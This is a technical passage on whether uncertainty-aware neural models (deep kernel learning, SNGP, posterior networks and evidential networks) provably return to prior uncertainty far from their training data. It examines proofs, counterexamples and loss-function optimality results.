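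Noise in the values weakens this effect, as does the small constant that software usually adds to the diagonal of K for numerical stability. The effect still shows that the figures for a single point are optimistic. It also shows why the theorem needs a finite number of inducing points, because the variance at any fixed distance along the line goes to zero as n grows.

### Kernels for which the proof fails

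The proof requires the prior variance k(z, z) to stay constant and the covariance with each inducing point to approach zero as z moves away from the inducing points. Several standard kernels lack at least one of these properties.

The linear kernel k(z, z′) = zᵀz′ lacks both. Its prior variance, ‖z‖², grows without bound, so the posterior variance has no finite limit to return to. With one noise-free inducing point z₁, the posterior variance is the squared length of the part of z perpendicular to z₁, so it is zero at every multiple of z₁, however large. If the value at z₁ is uncertain, the variance along that ray does grow, but so does the predicted score. Suppose a two-class model's score has a mean two standard deviations above zero, and the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to δ. The predicted probability then approaches 98%, the chance that a normal variable with that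 mean and standard deviation is positive, so the classifier remains confident even though the variance is unbounded.

A periodic kernel has constant prior variance, but the covariance between a test input and an inducing point returns to its maximum after each full period. With one noise-free inducing point on a line, the posterior variance therefore drops to zero at every multiple of the period from that point.

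The arc-cosine kernel matters more here, because it describes a ReLU network with random weights and one infinitely wide hidden layer. Without offsets, and up to a constant factor, it is

k(z, z′) = ‖z‖·‖z′‖·(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π,

where θ is the angle between z and z′. A noise-free inducing point removes a share of the prior variance that depends on the angle alone. It removes 10% at 90 degrees, 37% at 60 degrees and all of it at 0 degrees, and these shares are the same at a distance of 10 as at 10,000. An input can thus be arbitrarily far away and have no uncertainty at all if it lies in the same direction as the inducing point.

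The return to the prior variance therefore comes from choosing a kernel that decays, and using a Gaussian process or another Bayesian model is not enough to guarantee it. With such a kernel, the predicted mean also returns to its prior value, so the model can't continue a trend beyond its data, whereas a model with a linear kernel can.

### Why random Fourier features do not inherit the limit

Inducing points are one way to make a Gaussian process scale. Another is to replace the kernel with a finite number of random cosines. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, use this approximation in SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which also constrains the encoder to preserve distances approximately. SNGP computes J features of the form

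φ_j(z) = √(2/J)·cos(w_j·z + b_j).

The model draws each entry of w_j from a standard normal distribution and each b_j uniformly between 0 and 2π, then holds them fixed. Its output is linear in the cosines defined by w_j and b_j, with a Gaussian prior on the output weights.

The approximation follows from the identity 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). In the product φ_j(z)φ_j(z′), the sum of the two angles contains 2b_j, so its cosine averages to zero over the random offset b_j. The difference is w_j·(z − z′), and its cosine averages to exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2) over the normally distributed w_j. This average is the RBF kernel with a length-scale of 1. The kernel decays with distance because it averages over infinitely many frequencies, whose cosines cancel more completely as the distance grows.

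With a finite number J of cosines, the cancellation is incomplete. At large distances the approximate kernel is an average of J terms with mean zero and variance 1, so it fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√J. The image models of Liu and colleagues used 1,024 cosines, which gives a standard deviation of 0.03. The true kernel falls below this at a distance of about 2.6, and beyond that the approximation is mostly noise. A finite sum of cosines along a line also returns arbitrarily close to its earlier values at arbitrarily large distances, but with a thousand random frequencies, near-complete returns are too far away to matter in practice.

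Let φ(z) be the vector of J cosine features at z, and let Φ be the matrix whose rows are these vectors for the N training points. For regression with unit noise and unit prior variance on the weights, the posterior covariance of the weights is Σ = (I + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, and the variance at z is φ(z)ᵀΣφ(z). As z moves out along a line, the products of different cosines average to zero and each squared cosine feature averages to 1/J, so the long-run average of the variance is the average of Σ's eigenvalues. Before training that average is 1, the prior variance, and each training point can only lower it.

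How far the variance falls far from the data depends on how the data spread over the cosines. The N training points add a total of about N to the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ, and the variance falls most when this total is spread evenly. The far-away average is then J/(J + N). With J = 1,024 cosines, this lower bound is 0.51 for a thousand training points and 0.001 for a million. If the training features occupy only a few directions, the actual value stays well above the bound. But once every direction has received some data, more of the same data pushes the variance towards zero everywhere, even where there are no data. Gaussian process researchers call this effect variance starvation.

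Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated it on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data between −3 and 3. SNGP had a wide uncertainty interval in the gap after training on 1,000 points, but after training on a million points from the same distribution, its interval there was as narrow as where it had data. DUE, with 20 inducing points, gave similar intervals in the gap for both training set sizes. This is a single toy problem, and a gap between two clusters is not the same as a distant region, but the result is consistent with the formula.

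An experiment by Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* points the other way. They fitted the same kind of problem with three models, which were an exact Gaussian process, a random-feature approximation and an inducing-point approximation. The random features reproduced the exact result apart from some "periodic artifacts", but the inducing-point model did not return to its prior in the gap or at the two ends of the plot. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Charpentier and colleagues, which concerns a limit that a finite plot can't show. It does show that a model with the guarantee can look worse over the range that matters than one without it. Liu and colleagues add that a more modern treatment of the inducing points might solve the problem.

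Their paper also contains a proof that SNGP's predictions tend to uniform class probabilities far from the data. The proposition defines the kernel through the random cosines, but the proof then replaces it with the exact RBF kernel and relies on that kernel's decay. The proof therefore holds for the model that SNGP approximates, but not for SNGP with any finite number of cosines. Enough cosines make the approximation as accurate as one likes over any bounded region of feature space, but for a fixed number of cosines it fails as the distance grows without bound.

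In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues always applied layer normalisation before the cosines, so the features could not go to infinity. Along almost any ray, the features converge to a single point, and the variance converges to its value there, which may be high or low. With this design, even an exact RBF kernel would not guarantee that the variance returns to its prior value along a ray. Bounded features help the approximation, however, because the cosines need to be accurate only over a limited region.

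### From variance to a usable uncertainty score

The theorem is about the variance of the function that the Gaussian process models. In regression, this variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the noise variance σ² is the aleatoric part. Standard deep kernel models use the same σ² for all inputs, so they can't represent noise that varies with the input. Charpentier and colleagues list this failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty as a limitation of deep kernel learning. In their summary of the four methods, it is the only one that does not support choosing actions by aleatoric and by epistemic uncertainty separately.

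Classification mixes the two kinds of uncertainty further. DUE runs one Gaussian process per class, draws 32 samples of the class scores, converts each sample to probabilities and averages them. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of that average, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the average can be 50:50 either because the scores are equal with almost no variance or because their variance is very large. The entropy is the same in both cases.

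A return to the prior variance also does not guarantee high entropy. DUE gives each class a constant prior mean and learns it during training. Far from the inducing points, the class scores return to these constants. If the constants are 0 and 3 for two classes and the prior variance is small, the model gives the second class a probability of about 95% on every sufficiently distant input. If the classes share one prior variance, fixing all the prior means at the same value removes this problem, because the averaged probabilities then become uniform in the limit.

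In their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues compared two uncertainty measures on classification problems with two input dimensions. The variance of the class scores followed the distance from the data more closely, while a measure based on the predicted probabilities was more strongly affected by the boundary between the classes. For their image benchmarks, they ranked inputs by a third measure, K/(K + Σₖ exp(hₖ)), where K is the number of classes and hₖ is the score of class k. Even if every class score returns to a prior mean of zero, this measure equals only one half. It approaches its maximum of 1 only when all the class scores are strongly negative.

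## Why density-based evidential networks lose evidence far away

A deep kernel model returns to its prior variance because its kernel decays with distance. In a posterior network, evidence is instead proportional to an estimated density of the features. Since a density integrates to one, it must be small over most of an infinite feature space. This does not guarantee that the density is small along any particular ray, so the proof needs a further condition on it.

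### How the two networks compute evidence

In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier and colleagues use one normalizing flow per class. Each flow g maps the features to a space where they should follow a standard normal distribution, so the density at z is

p(z) = φ(g(z)) · |det ∂g/∂z|,

where φ is the standard normal density and the determinant corrects for how much g stretches the space around z. If class k has N_k training examples and density p_k, its Dirichlet parameter is

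α_k = 1 + N_k · p_k(z).

The network has no separate classifier, because the class with the largest N_k · p_k(z) gets the highest probability. Where every class density is close to zero, all the parameters are close to 1, their values under the flat prior.

The natural posterior network has a single flow, with evidence n = N·p(z). If its linear layer and a softmax give class probabilities q, and the fixed prior prediction q₀ has an evidence of n₀, the final prediction is the weighted average

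(n₀q₀ + nq) / (n₀ + n).

For K classes, q₀ gives each class a probability of 1/K and n₀ equals K, so with no added evidence the result is again the flat Dirichlet distribution.

Suppose there are three classes and two features, the density is a standard normal centred on the training data, and the budget N is 1,000. The table shows one input near the centre and two farther out.

| Distance from centre | Density | Evidence n | Linear layer's prediction | Weight on that prediction | Final prediction |
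|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.097 | 96.5 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 97% | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 1.8 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 37% | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 |
| 6 | 0.0000000024 | 0.0000024 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00008% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The linear layer becomes more confident with distance, as softmax classifiers on ReLU encoders tend to. The model offsets this by giving the layer almost no weight far away. Weight shifts abruptly from the layer to the prior because a Gaussian density falls steeply. The two have equal weight at a distance of 2.8, and cutting the prior evidence from 3 to 0.3 would move that point only to 3.5.

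### The budget and the number of features

The choice of N matters more than this example suggests, because densities become tiny in many dimensions. If H features follow a standard normal distribution, the average density at a point drawn from that distribution is (4π)^(−H/2). For 16 features this is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. If N is 50,000, one for each training example, the average evidence would be 0.00008, and the model's predictions would be close to the prior even on its own training data. This may be why the original posterior network, which sets N to the training set size, did worse with 32 features than with 6 or 10 on both its tabular datasets.

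For the natural posterior network, Charpentier and colleagues therefore made the budget grow exponentially with H. The largest budget they tried, (4π)^(H/2), gives an average evidence of 1 in the standard normal case. They found that budgets of this kind worked more reliably than one equal to the training set size when H was large. However, evidence is then no longer a literal number of observations, because the total over feature space is the same whether the model has trained on a thousand examples or a million.

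Steep decay also makes these models hard to train. If a training input's features start where the density is almost zero, small changes to the encoder barely affect the prediction, so the loss has almost no gradient. In an extreme case from the ablations in *Posterior Network*, Charpentier and colleagues trained an encoder first, froze it, and then fitted only the flows to motor-fault data with nine classes. Accuracy was 98% with batch normalisation between the encoder and flows, but 15% without it, close to the 11% expected from guessing. They suggest that batch normalisation helps by moving the features to where the density is not zero. A model with almost no evidence anywhere still satisfies the theorem about distant inputs, because the theorem places no condition on the evidence near the data. The natural posterior network reduces the problem with a warm-up phase, in which the flow learns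 the density of the features before joint training begins.

### The theorem and a gap in its proof

The normalisation argument in *Posterior Network* limits the total misplaced density but not its location. The appendix to *Natural Posterior Network* proves the ray guarantee for a ReLU encoder with independent rows and a density with bounded derivatives. Under these conditions, for almost any x, p(f(δx)) and the evidence both tend to zero as δ grows.

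The proof begins with the encoder lemma, by which the features move along a half-line, z = δVx + a, beyond some δ*. Charpentier and colleagues then treat the density on this half-line as a function of δ alone, and state that its integral is finite because p integrates to one over the whole feature space. They finish with a calculus lemma that a non-negative function on a half-line must tend to zero if it has a finite integral and a bounded derivative. If the function kept returning to some height ε > 0, the bounded slope would give every peak at least a certain width, and infinitely many such peaks would have infinite total area.

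The claim about the finite integral is correct when there is one feature. With two or more, a half-line has no area or volume, so the integral over the whole space puts no limit on the integral along it. A counterexample with two features, u and v, is a density with a ridge along the positive u-axis, beginning at u = 1. At position u, the ridge's height is proportional to 1/u, and it slopes down to zero within a distance of 1/u on either side. Its cross-section then has an area proportional to 1/u², so its total mass is finite, but the integral of 1/u along the crest is infinite. The ridge's height and width shrink in proportion, so its sides have the same slope everywhere and the density also satisfies the condition on derivatives.

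The density on the tapering ridge still tends to zero, which suggests that the theorem is true and only the proof needs changing. Working in the full feature space instead of on the half-line repairs the proof.

Suppose p did not tend to zero far from the origin. Then for some ε > 0 there would be points z₁, z₂, … going to infinity, each with density at least ε. Let L be the bound on the gradient. Within a distance of ε/(2L) from any of these points, the density falls by at most ε/2, so it is at least ε/2 throughout a ball of that radius. The balls all have the same volume, so each holds at least some fixed mass. Since the points go to infinity, we can choose infinitely many whose balls do not overlap. Their combined mass would be infinite, but the total is one. So p(z) must tend to zero as ‖z‖ goes to infinity.

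This version requires only Vx ≠ 0, so that the features diverge, rather than the independent-rows condition, but it gives no rate. In 16 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a density with a total mass of one can have an enormous number of distant bumps before it has to decay.

### Densities with unbounded derivatives

A guarantee about every ray requires the bound on the gradient. If the ridge instead keeps a constant height while its width shrinks like 1/u², its mass is still finite, but its sides steepen without limit and the density along its crest never falls. An input whose features follow the crest then keeps the same evidence at any δ.

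Charpentier and colleagues prove a weaker result for such densities: the limit holds "in density", meaning that the share of values of δ at which p exceeds any given threshold tends to zero. Their argument again relies on a finite integral along the half-line, and the level ridge is a counterexample for the one ray that follows it.

The weaker conclusion still holds for almost every x. In polar coordinates around a, the total mass is an integral over all directions of the integral of p along each half-line from a, weighted by r^(H−1), where r is the distance from a. The total mass is finite and the weight is at least 1 beyond r = 1, so the unweighted integral over that region can be infinite only for a set of directions with measure zero. If V has independent rows, Vx can point in any direction, and the inputs for which it points in one of these exceptional directions have zero volume. For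 every other input, the stretches of the ray where p exceeds a given threshold have a finite total length, so evidence could still spike repeatedly, but only over ever shorter stretches.

The independent-rows condition matters here, although the encoder lemma does not need it. In an encoder with one input and two features, all positive inputs lie on the same ray, so their features eventually follow the same half-line. A single level ridge along that half-line would keep the evidence high for half of all extreme inputs. A bounded gradient rules this out regardless of the number of features.

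### Gaussian mixtures and radial flows

A direct proof avoids the problem for Gaussian mixtures, the densities that the experiments mainly use. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of finitely many Gaussian densities. Each density tends to zero far from its centre, so the sum does too.

A radial flow pushes points away from a centre c or pulls them towards it:

g(z) = z + b(z − c)/(s + r).

Here r is the distance from z to c, and b and s are learned numbers, with s positive. The flow moves every z by less than |b|, so as z goes to infinity, g(z) does too, and the standard normal density at g(z) goes to zero. The determinant tends to 1 because the flow hardly changes the spacing between distant points, so the product of the density and the determinant tends to zero. The same is true of several stacked radial flows, since their total displacement is bounded. The determinant formula in *Natural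 Posterior Network* divides by a factor that it should multiply by, but this factor also tends to 1, so the limit is still zero.

The argument also implies that, far enough out, the logarithm of the evidence falls roughly like −‖z‖²/2, so the evidence approaches zero much faster than the variance of a Gaussian process with a rational quadratic kernel approaches its limit. But this rate depends on distance in feature space, so the required δ can still be very large when ‖Vx‖ is small.

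Charpentier and colleagues also tried masked autoregressive flows, which the direct proof does not cover. These flows treat each feature as a Gaussian variable whose mean and width depend on the features before it, and the width is usually the exponential of a network's output. A flow of this type can have unbounded derivatives with only three features, although the paper describes them as "very unlikely pathological behavior". Let the first feature z₁ be standard normal. When z₁ and z₂ are positive, let the width of the second feature grow like exp(z₁) and the width of the third shrink like exp(−z₂). At the point (t, exp(t), 0), the first two features contribute factors of about exp(−t²/2) and exp(−t) to the density, while the third contributes exp(exp(t)), so the density goes to infinity as t grows.

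However, that point moves along a curve, and the theorem is about straight lines. If the widths come from ReLU networks, their logarithms change at most linearly along a ray, while the exponent of at least one Gaussian falls quadratically. The density therefore vanishes along every ray for a single layer of this flow. This argument does not extend to the models, which stacked 4 to 16 layers. Capping the logarithms of the widths would restore the guarantee for any number of layers, because the flow then could not bring distant points close to the origin or stretch space without limit.

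### What it means to recover the prior

As n goes to zero, the total evidence tends to n₀ and, in classification, the prediction tends to q₀. What the model then predicts depends entirely on the prior. *Natural Posterior Network* uses these settings:

| Task | Prior evidence | Prediction with no added evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with K classes | K | Probability 1/K for each class |
| Regression | 1 | Normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 |
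| Counts | 1 | Poisson distribution with mean 1 |

For classification, the entropy of the predicted probabilities rises to its maximum, which is 2.30 for ten classes, only if the prior is uniform. If 95% of the patients in a medical dataset were healthy and the designer used these class frequencies as the prior, the model would predict "healthy" with 95% probability for every sufficiently distant scan. Its evidence would correctly be near zero, but its entropy would be low.

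In regression, the targets are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so the prior prediction is ten times as spread out as the training outcomes, which is a sensible way to express ignorance. But the theorem does not quite guarantee that the model reaches this prior. In classification, it is enough that the evidence n tends to zero, because class probabilities are bounded. In regression, the mean predicted by a linear layer can grow in proportion to δ, so the final mean, which averages this prediction with the prior mean, returns to the prior mean only if n times the predicted mean also tends to zero. On the tapering ridge, n falls like 1/δ while the predicted mean grows like δ, so their product stays constant and the final mean never returns to the prior mean. Gaussian mixtures and radial flows avoid this because their density shrinks faster than any power of δ grows.

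The count prior is harder to defend. One experiment predicts hourly bike rentals, which are often in the hundreds. Far from the data, the model predicts about one rental, with a much narrower spread than it gives for an ordinary busy hour. A Poisson distribution with mean 1 has an entropy of about 1.3, compared with about 4.1 for one with mean 200, so a user who looked only at the entropy would conclude that the model was more certain about the distant input. The evidence still falls to zero, and Charpentier and colleagues use it, rather than the entropy, for detection on this task.

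Their ensemble version adds its members' evidence before averaging with the prior. A finite sum of terms that go to zero also goes to zero, so the ray guarantee still holds. At any finite distance, however, one member with misplaced evidence can keep the whole ensemble confident.

### When neighbours supply the evidence

Many datasets are graphs, such as scientific papers connected by citations, in which a node's neighbours help to predict its class. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier et al., 2021) extends the posterior network to graphs. The model first computes evidence for every node from its own features, using an encoder and one radial flow per class. For each class, each node then receives a weighted average of all nodes' evidence. The weights come from personalized PageRank. The weight that node v gives to node u is the long-run probability that a random walker is at u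 if it starts at v, follows edges, and regularly jumps back to v. The weights that v gives add up to 1.

The paper's first theorem repeats the ray guarantee, but only for a node that receives nothing from other nodes ("without network effects"). It relies on the earlier lemma, whose proof has a gap, but the gap does not affect the result here because the model uses radial flows. The second theorem is that a node's final evidence rises whenever a neighbour's evidence rises. This follows directly from the averaging, which makes the final evidence a sum with positive weights.

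Together, the two theorems imply that a connected node generally does not lose all its evidence. Suppose the average gives a node's own evidence a weight of 0.2 and other nodes' evidence a total weight of 0.8, and each node starts with an evidence of 50. Multiplying the node's features by an ever larger δ brings its own evidence to zero, but the average falls only from 50 to 40. The average reaches zero only if every contributing node loses its evidence.

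Stadler and colleagues intend this, because they assume that connected nodes tend to be alike. If so, a paper with a corrupted abstract but normal citations is still easy to classify. When they replaced the features of some nodes in the CoraML citation network with Gaussian noise, the model classified 82% of these nodes correctly, compared with 17% to 21% for the four other graph models in the main comparison. However, the final evidence detected the corrupted nodes little better than chance. The evidence from each node's own features separated them perfectly from the rest, so detecting unusual features requires the evidence from before the averaging.

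The loss of evidence also protects neighbouring nodes, because a node with almost no evidence adds almost nothing to their class counts. Accuracy fell by less than 5% when noise was added to 80% of the nodes, while competing models lost more than 50% with noise in only 20%. This protection is more useful in practice than the limit itself, and it requires only that evidence be low at the distances the noise reaches. CoraML's features record which words a paper contains, so Gaussian noise is far outside the range of valid inputs. Real papers with low feature evidence were less unusual, and several had abstracts that began with a report number and a date.

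### A reuse of the theorem in cell biology

*PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) applies the natural posterior network to experiments in which biologists alter the activity of a gene in a cell and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. The model must predict this change for genes not altered in the training experiments and indicate which predictions are reliable. It outputs a distribution over the activity of many genes at once, so the prior is multivariate.

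The model uses the average profile of unaltered cells as the prior's mean, so with no evidence it predicts that altering the gene has no effect. Unlike a uniform prediction over classes, this is a substantive biological claim, and for some genes it is correct. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a confident prediction of no effect and a fallback to the prior can look alike, and that only the evidence distinguishes them. The choice of mean also appears to affect accuracy. The correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.58 for the full model and 0.43 when they replaced the profile with zeros.

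The paper states that the design "has been proven to drive the estimated evidence towards zero" for out-of-distribution inputs, such as those far from the training set. The theorem does not establish this for an unseen gene. The model represents each gene by a fixed vector from the pretrained network scGPT. There are finitely many genes, each with a vector of finite length, and multiplying a vector by δ does not produce another gene, so the limit along a ray does not apply. An unseen gene may well have a vector close to those of familiar genes.

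The support for the model is experimental. On a dataset where researchers altered genes in pairs, its confidence fell as the number of unseen genes in the pair rose from zero to two. But the confidence score combines the evidence with the entropy of the prediction, and one term in the training loss directly trains the ranking of these scores, so the result supports the whole system but does not show how much the density contributes. Another loss term counteracts vanishing gradients where evidence is low, a problem that batch normalisation and warm-up address in the earlier networks. Without this term, the correlation with the measured changes was only 0.22.

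## Evidential networks trained by their loss alone

A posterior network's evidence vanishes far from the data because its density vanishes there. The better-known evidential models, the classifier of Sensoy and colleagues and the regression model of Amini and colleagues, do not estimate a density. Their last layer outputs the evidence directly, so that layer's behaviour along a ray determines whether uncertainty rises or falls.

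### The limit along a ray for classifiers

Far along a ray, class k has the score δ(vₖ·x) + aₖ, as in a softmax classifier, where vₖ is row k of the slope matrix. A final activation turns each score into evidence eₖ. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, and other common choices are the exponential and softplus, which is log(1 + eᵗ) for a score t. All three go to infinity as the score goes to infinity, and to zero as it goes to negative infinity.

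Vacuity is K/(K + Σₖ eₖ), so its limit depends on the signs of the slopes vₖ·x. If any slope is positive, that class's evidence grows without bound and vacuity tends to 0, its value under complete certainty. Vacuity tends to 1 only if all K slopes are negative. If the largest slope is zero, as in a dead region, the limit depends on the offsets.

Suppose one of ten classes has a slope of 0.5, the other nine have slopes of −0.5, and all offsets are zero. The vacuity is then:

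| δ | ReLU evidence | Softplus evidence | Exponential evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 to any practical precision |

If the signs of ten slopes were independent coin flips, all ten would be negative for only one direction in 1,024. This illustrates how restrictive the condition is, but it isn't an estimate for real networks, because training makes the slopes depend on one another.

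The cause is the same linear growth that makes softmax classifiers overconfident. With ReLU evidence and two positive slopes of 0.3 and 0.2, the expected probabilities tend to 60% and 40%, whereas a softmax classifier would approach 100% for one class. The evidential network's prediction looks more cautious, but its evidence for those exact probabilities grows without limit.

No loss that depends only on the outputs at the training inputs can fix this. Consider an example with one input dimension, where class A is at x = −1 and class B is at x = 1. One network has the scores −5x for A and 5x for B. Another has 5 − 5|x + 1| for A and 5 − 5|x − 1| for B, which a few ReLU units can compute. With ReLU evidence, both give the correct class 5 units of evidence at its training point and the other class none, so they have the same loss. At x = 10, the first network's vacuity is 0.04 and the second's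 is 1. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, would tend to favour the first network because its scores are straight lines.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) report a toy experiment consistent with this in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* They trained small networks on 1,000 points from three clusters in a plane. The epistemic uncertainty of a network trained by its loss alone did not distinguish the clusters from the empty regions around them. They attribute other models' better results to a density or to OOD examples in training. OOD examples constrain the evidence near them, but farther out along a ray the signs of the slopes again determine the limit.

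### The same limit in regression

The network of Amini and colleagues has four outputs for each input. One is the predicted mean γ. The others are κ (ν in the original paper), which counts the virtual observations behind that mean, and α and β, which describe the noise. The aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is

β / (κ(α − 1)).

Softplus keeps κ, β and α − 1 positive. It also makes each of them, far along a ray, grow linearly if its score has a positive slope and shrink exponentially toward zero if the slope is negative.

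| Slope for β | Slope for κ | Slope for α − 1 | Epistemic variance as δ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Falls to 0 like 1/δ |
| + | + | − | Goes to infinity |
| + | − | + or − | Goes to infinity |
| − | + | + | Falls to 0 exponentially |
| − | + | − | Either, depending on which slope is steeper |
| − | − | + | Either, depending on which slope is steeper |
| − | − | − | Either, depending on whether β shrinks faster than κ(α − 1) |

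If all three slopes are 0.5 and the offsets are zero, the epistemic variance falls from 1.03 at δ = 1 to 0.20 at δ = 10 and 0.02 at δ = 100. Amini and colleagues saw the variance rise just outside the training interval of their cubic curve. That rise is compatible with most rows of the table, including those in which the variance later falls.

The epistemic variance can go to infinity for the wrong reason. It always equals the aleatoric variance divided by κ. In the second row of the table, κ grows, which corresponds to estimating the mean from more and more observations. The epistemic variance rises only because the estimated noise rises even faster than κ.

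The loss also fails to determine κ at the training inputs. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) write it out as a likelihood term plus a penalty. For fixed γ and α, the likelihood term depends on κ and β only through the combination β(1 + κ)/κ. This fixes the total variance but not how it divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. With α = 3, the following two outputs fit any data equally well:

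| κ | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Only the penalty, |y − γ|·(2κ + α), separates them. It is smaller for smaller κ, so wherever the outcomes are noisy, the loss keeps falling as κ and β shrink to zero together. In that limit, the model attributes all the variance to a lack of knowledge, even where data are plentiful. If training stops earlier, the division between noise and lack of knowledge presumably depends on the network's initial weights and training schedule. According to Shen and colleagues, Meinert and colleagues found that the optimum of this loss is a degenerate distribution, and Jürgens and colleagues (2024) proved that losses of this type have no unique optimum.

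### What the classification loss fixes at the training inputs

For classification, the optimum at the training inputs has an exact formula. Most of the theory concerns a loss with two terms for each training example. The first is the average of −log p_y, where y is the observed label and the class probabilities p are drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution. The second is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the network's distribution from a prior Dirichlet distribution with parameters α, which are usually all 1. Let α₀ be the sum of these parameters and let ν = 1/λ.

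For a single example with label y, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the prior with ν added to the parameter of class y, as if it had seen that label ν times. Now suppose that the same input can have different labels, with true probabilities P. The log-density of a Dirichlet distribution is linear in its parameters, apart from a normalising constant, so averaging the loss over the labels averages the parameters of these targets. The optimum is

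Dir(α + νP).

Carlotti and colleagues derive this formula, which is a special case of a result that Shen and colleagues proved earlier. Both proofs assume that the network can represent any function, that training finds the global minimum, and that the loss is averaged over the true data distribution instead of a finite sample.

Since the probabilities in P add up to 1, the parameters add up to α₀ + ν and the vacuity is K/(α₀ + ν) at every input in the training distribution. With ten classes, a flat prior and ν = 100, the vacuity is 10/110, or about 0.09, regardless of the size of the training set. With three classes and ν = 27, the optimum is (28, 1, 1) for an input that always belongs to the first class and (10, 10, 10) for one that is equally likely to belong to any of the three. Both optima represent 27 observations, a number the designer chose by setting ν.

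The formula doesn't exactly describe the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues, because the penalty in that loss leaves out the evidence for the correct class. If an input has only one possible label, the loss keeps falling as the evidence for that label grows, so no finite amount of evidence minimizes it. Shen and colleagues also cover a squared-error loss with the full KL penalty. Its optimum doesn't depend on the sample size either, but it has no closed form.

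Carlotti and colleagues tested the vacuity formula on 100,000 points from two well-separated clusters, using six values of ν from 1 to 500. Theory predicts a vacuity of 0.667 at ν = 1, 0.167 at ν = 10 and 0.020 at ν = 100, and the measured averages matched to three decimal places. Every run used the same number of points, so the experiment doesn't test whether sample size matters.

Shen and colleagues trained several evidential models on image datasets of increasing size and measured epistemic uncertainty on held-out test images. Accuracy rose with more data, but the uncertainty stayed almost constant. In a second experiment, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although λ does not affect how random the labels are.

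Their models included posterior networks, which train with an equivalent loss. That loss favours the same evidence ν at every training input, but the density's fixed total limits how much evidence it can provide. The encoder can reduce any resulting conflict by squeezing the training features into a smaller volume, where the density can be higher. The critique therefore applies to posterior networks near the data, but not to their ray guarantee, which comes from the density.

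The error from fixing ν depends on the amount of data. Jürgens and colleagues compare evidential models with a reference distribution, the spread of predictions from ordinary models that are each trained on a fresh dataset of the same size. For a fair coin tossed N times, the estimated probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 0.16 for 10 tosses, 0.05 for 100 and 0.005 for 10,000. The evidential optimum with ν = 100 has a standard deviation of 0.049 in all three cases. This is about right for 100 tosses, three times too narrow for 10 and ten times too wide for 10,000.

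According to Shen and colleagues, Jürgens and colleagues prove that for any data source, some λ makes the optimum differ from this reference. This result is weak on its own, because another λ might still match the reference. The exact formula implies the stronger result that no single λ is right for every sample size. Making ν grow with N would solve the problem for one coin, but a classifier also needs different amounts of evidence for inputs in crowded and sparse regions.

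### Whether a better loss could help

The loss might be badly designed. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) set two requirements for a good loss. As the sample grows, the uncertainty at the optimum should fall on average, and in the limit the predicted distribution should put all its mass on the true class probabilities. They studied a coin with an unknown probability of heads, which removes the input and makes the problem as easy as possible.

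Their first theorem covers losses that average an ordinary convex loss, such as squared error or log loss, over the predicted distribution. By Jensen's inequality, this average is never smaller than the loss at the distribution's mean, so concentrating the whole distribution on one value is always optimal. For example, if a coin is tossed once and lands heads, the loss is minimized by predicting with complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

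Adding a penalty for distance from a flat prior prevents this. Two further theorems state that the loss still fails if the penalty's weight λ is too large or too small. According to them, some uncertainty never disappears when λ is too large, and the optimum is again a single point when λ is too small. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0, when it is minus infinity. After correction, the result for small λ no longer holds, because the penalty for a single point is infinite for any positive λ. The failure for large λ occurs for every positive λ, because the optimum is a fixed distribution with some spread.

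The simulation in the 2022 paper seems to contradict this conclusion. It reports the entropy of the optimal distribution over the coin's probability, measured in bits on a grid of 1,000 bins, for which the maximum is about 9.97. With λ = 1 and a fair coin, the entropy falls steadily as the number of tosses grows. The table compares the reported values with two approximate calculations for the squared-error loss:

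| Tosses | Reported | Calculated, penalty counted once | Calculated, penalty counted at every toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.19 | 8.19 | 9.96 |
| 1,000 | 6.43 | 6.53 | 9.96 |
| 10,000 | 4.94 | 4.87 | 9.96 |
| 100,000 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 9.96 |

The reported values match a loss that counts the penalty once for the whole dataset, whereas the loss in the theorems, which evidential networks also use, counts it at every example. Counting it once amounts to a standard Bayesian update, in which the data gradually outweigh the prior. The simulation therefore appears to show a loss that works, and the argument against the usual loss depends on the formula for its optimum. Counting the penalty once has no direct equivalent in a neural network, because the network needs a separate distribution at each input and usually has only one label there.

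Bengs and colleagues (2023) asked whether any loss could work. With a strictly proper scoring rule for ordinary probability forecasts, forecasters minimize their expected loss only by reporting what they believe. Bengs and colleagues looked for an equivalent for beliefs about probabilities, where the loss compares a reported distribution with a single observed label.

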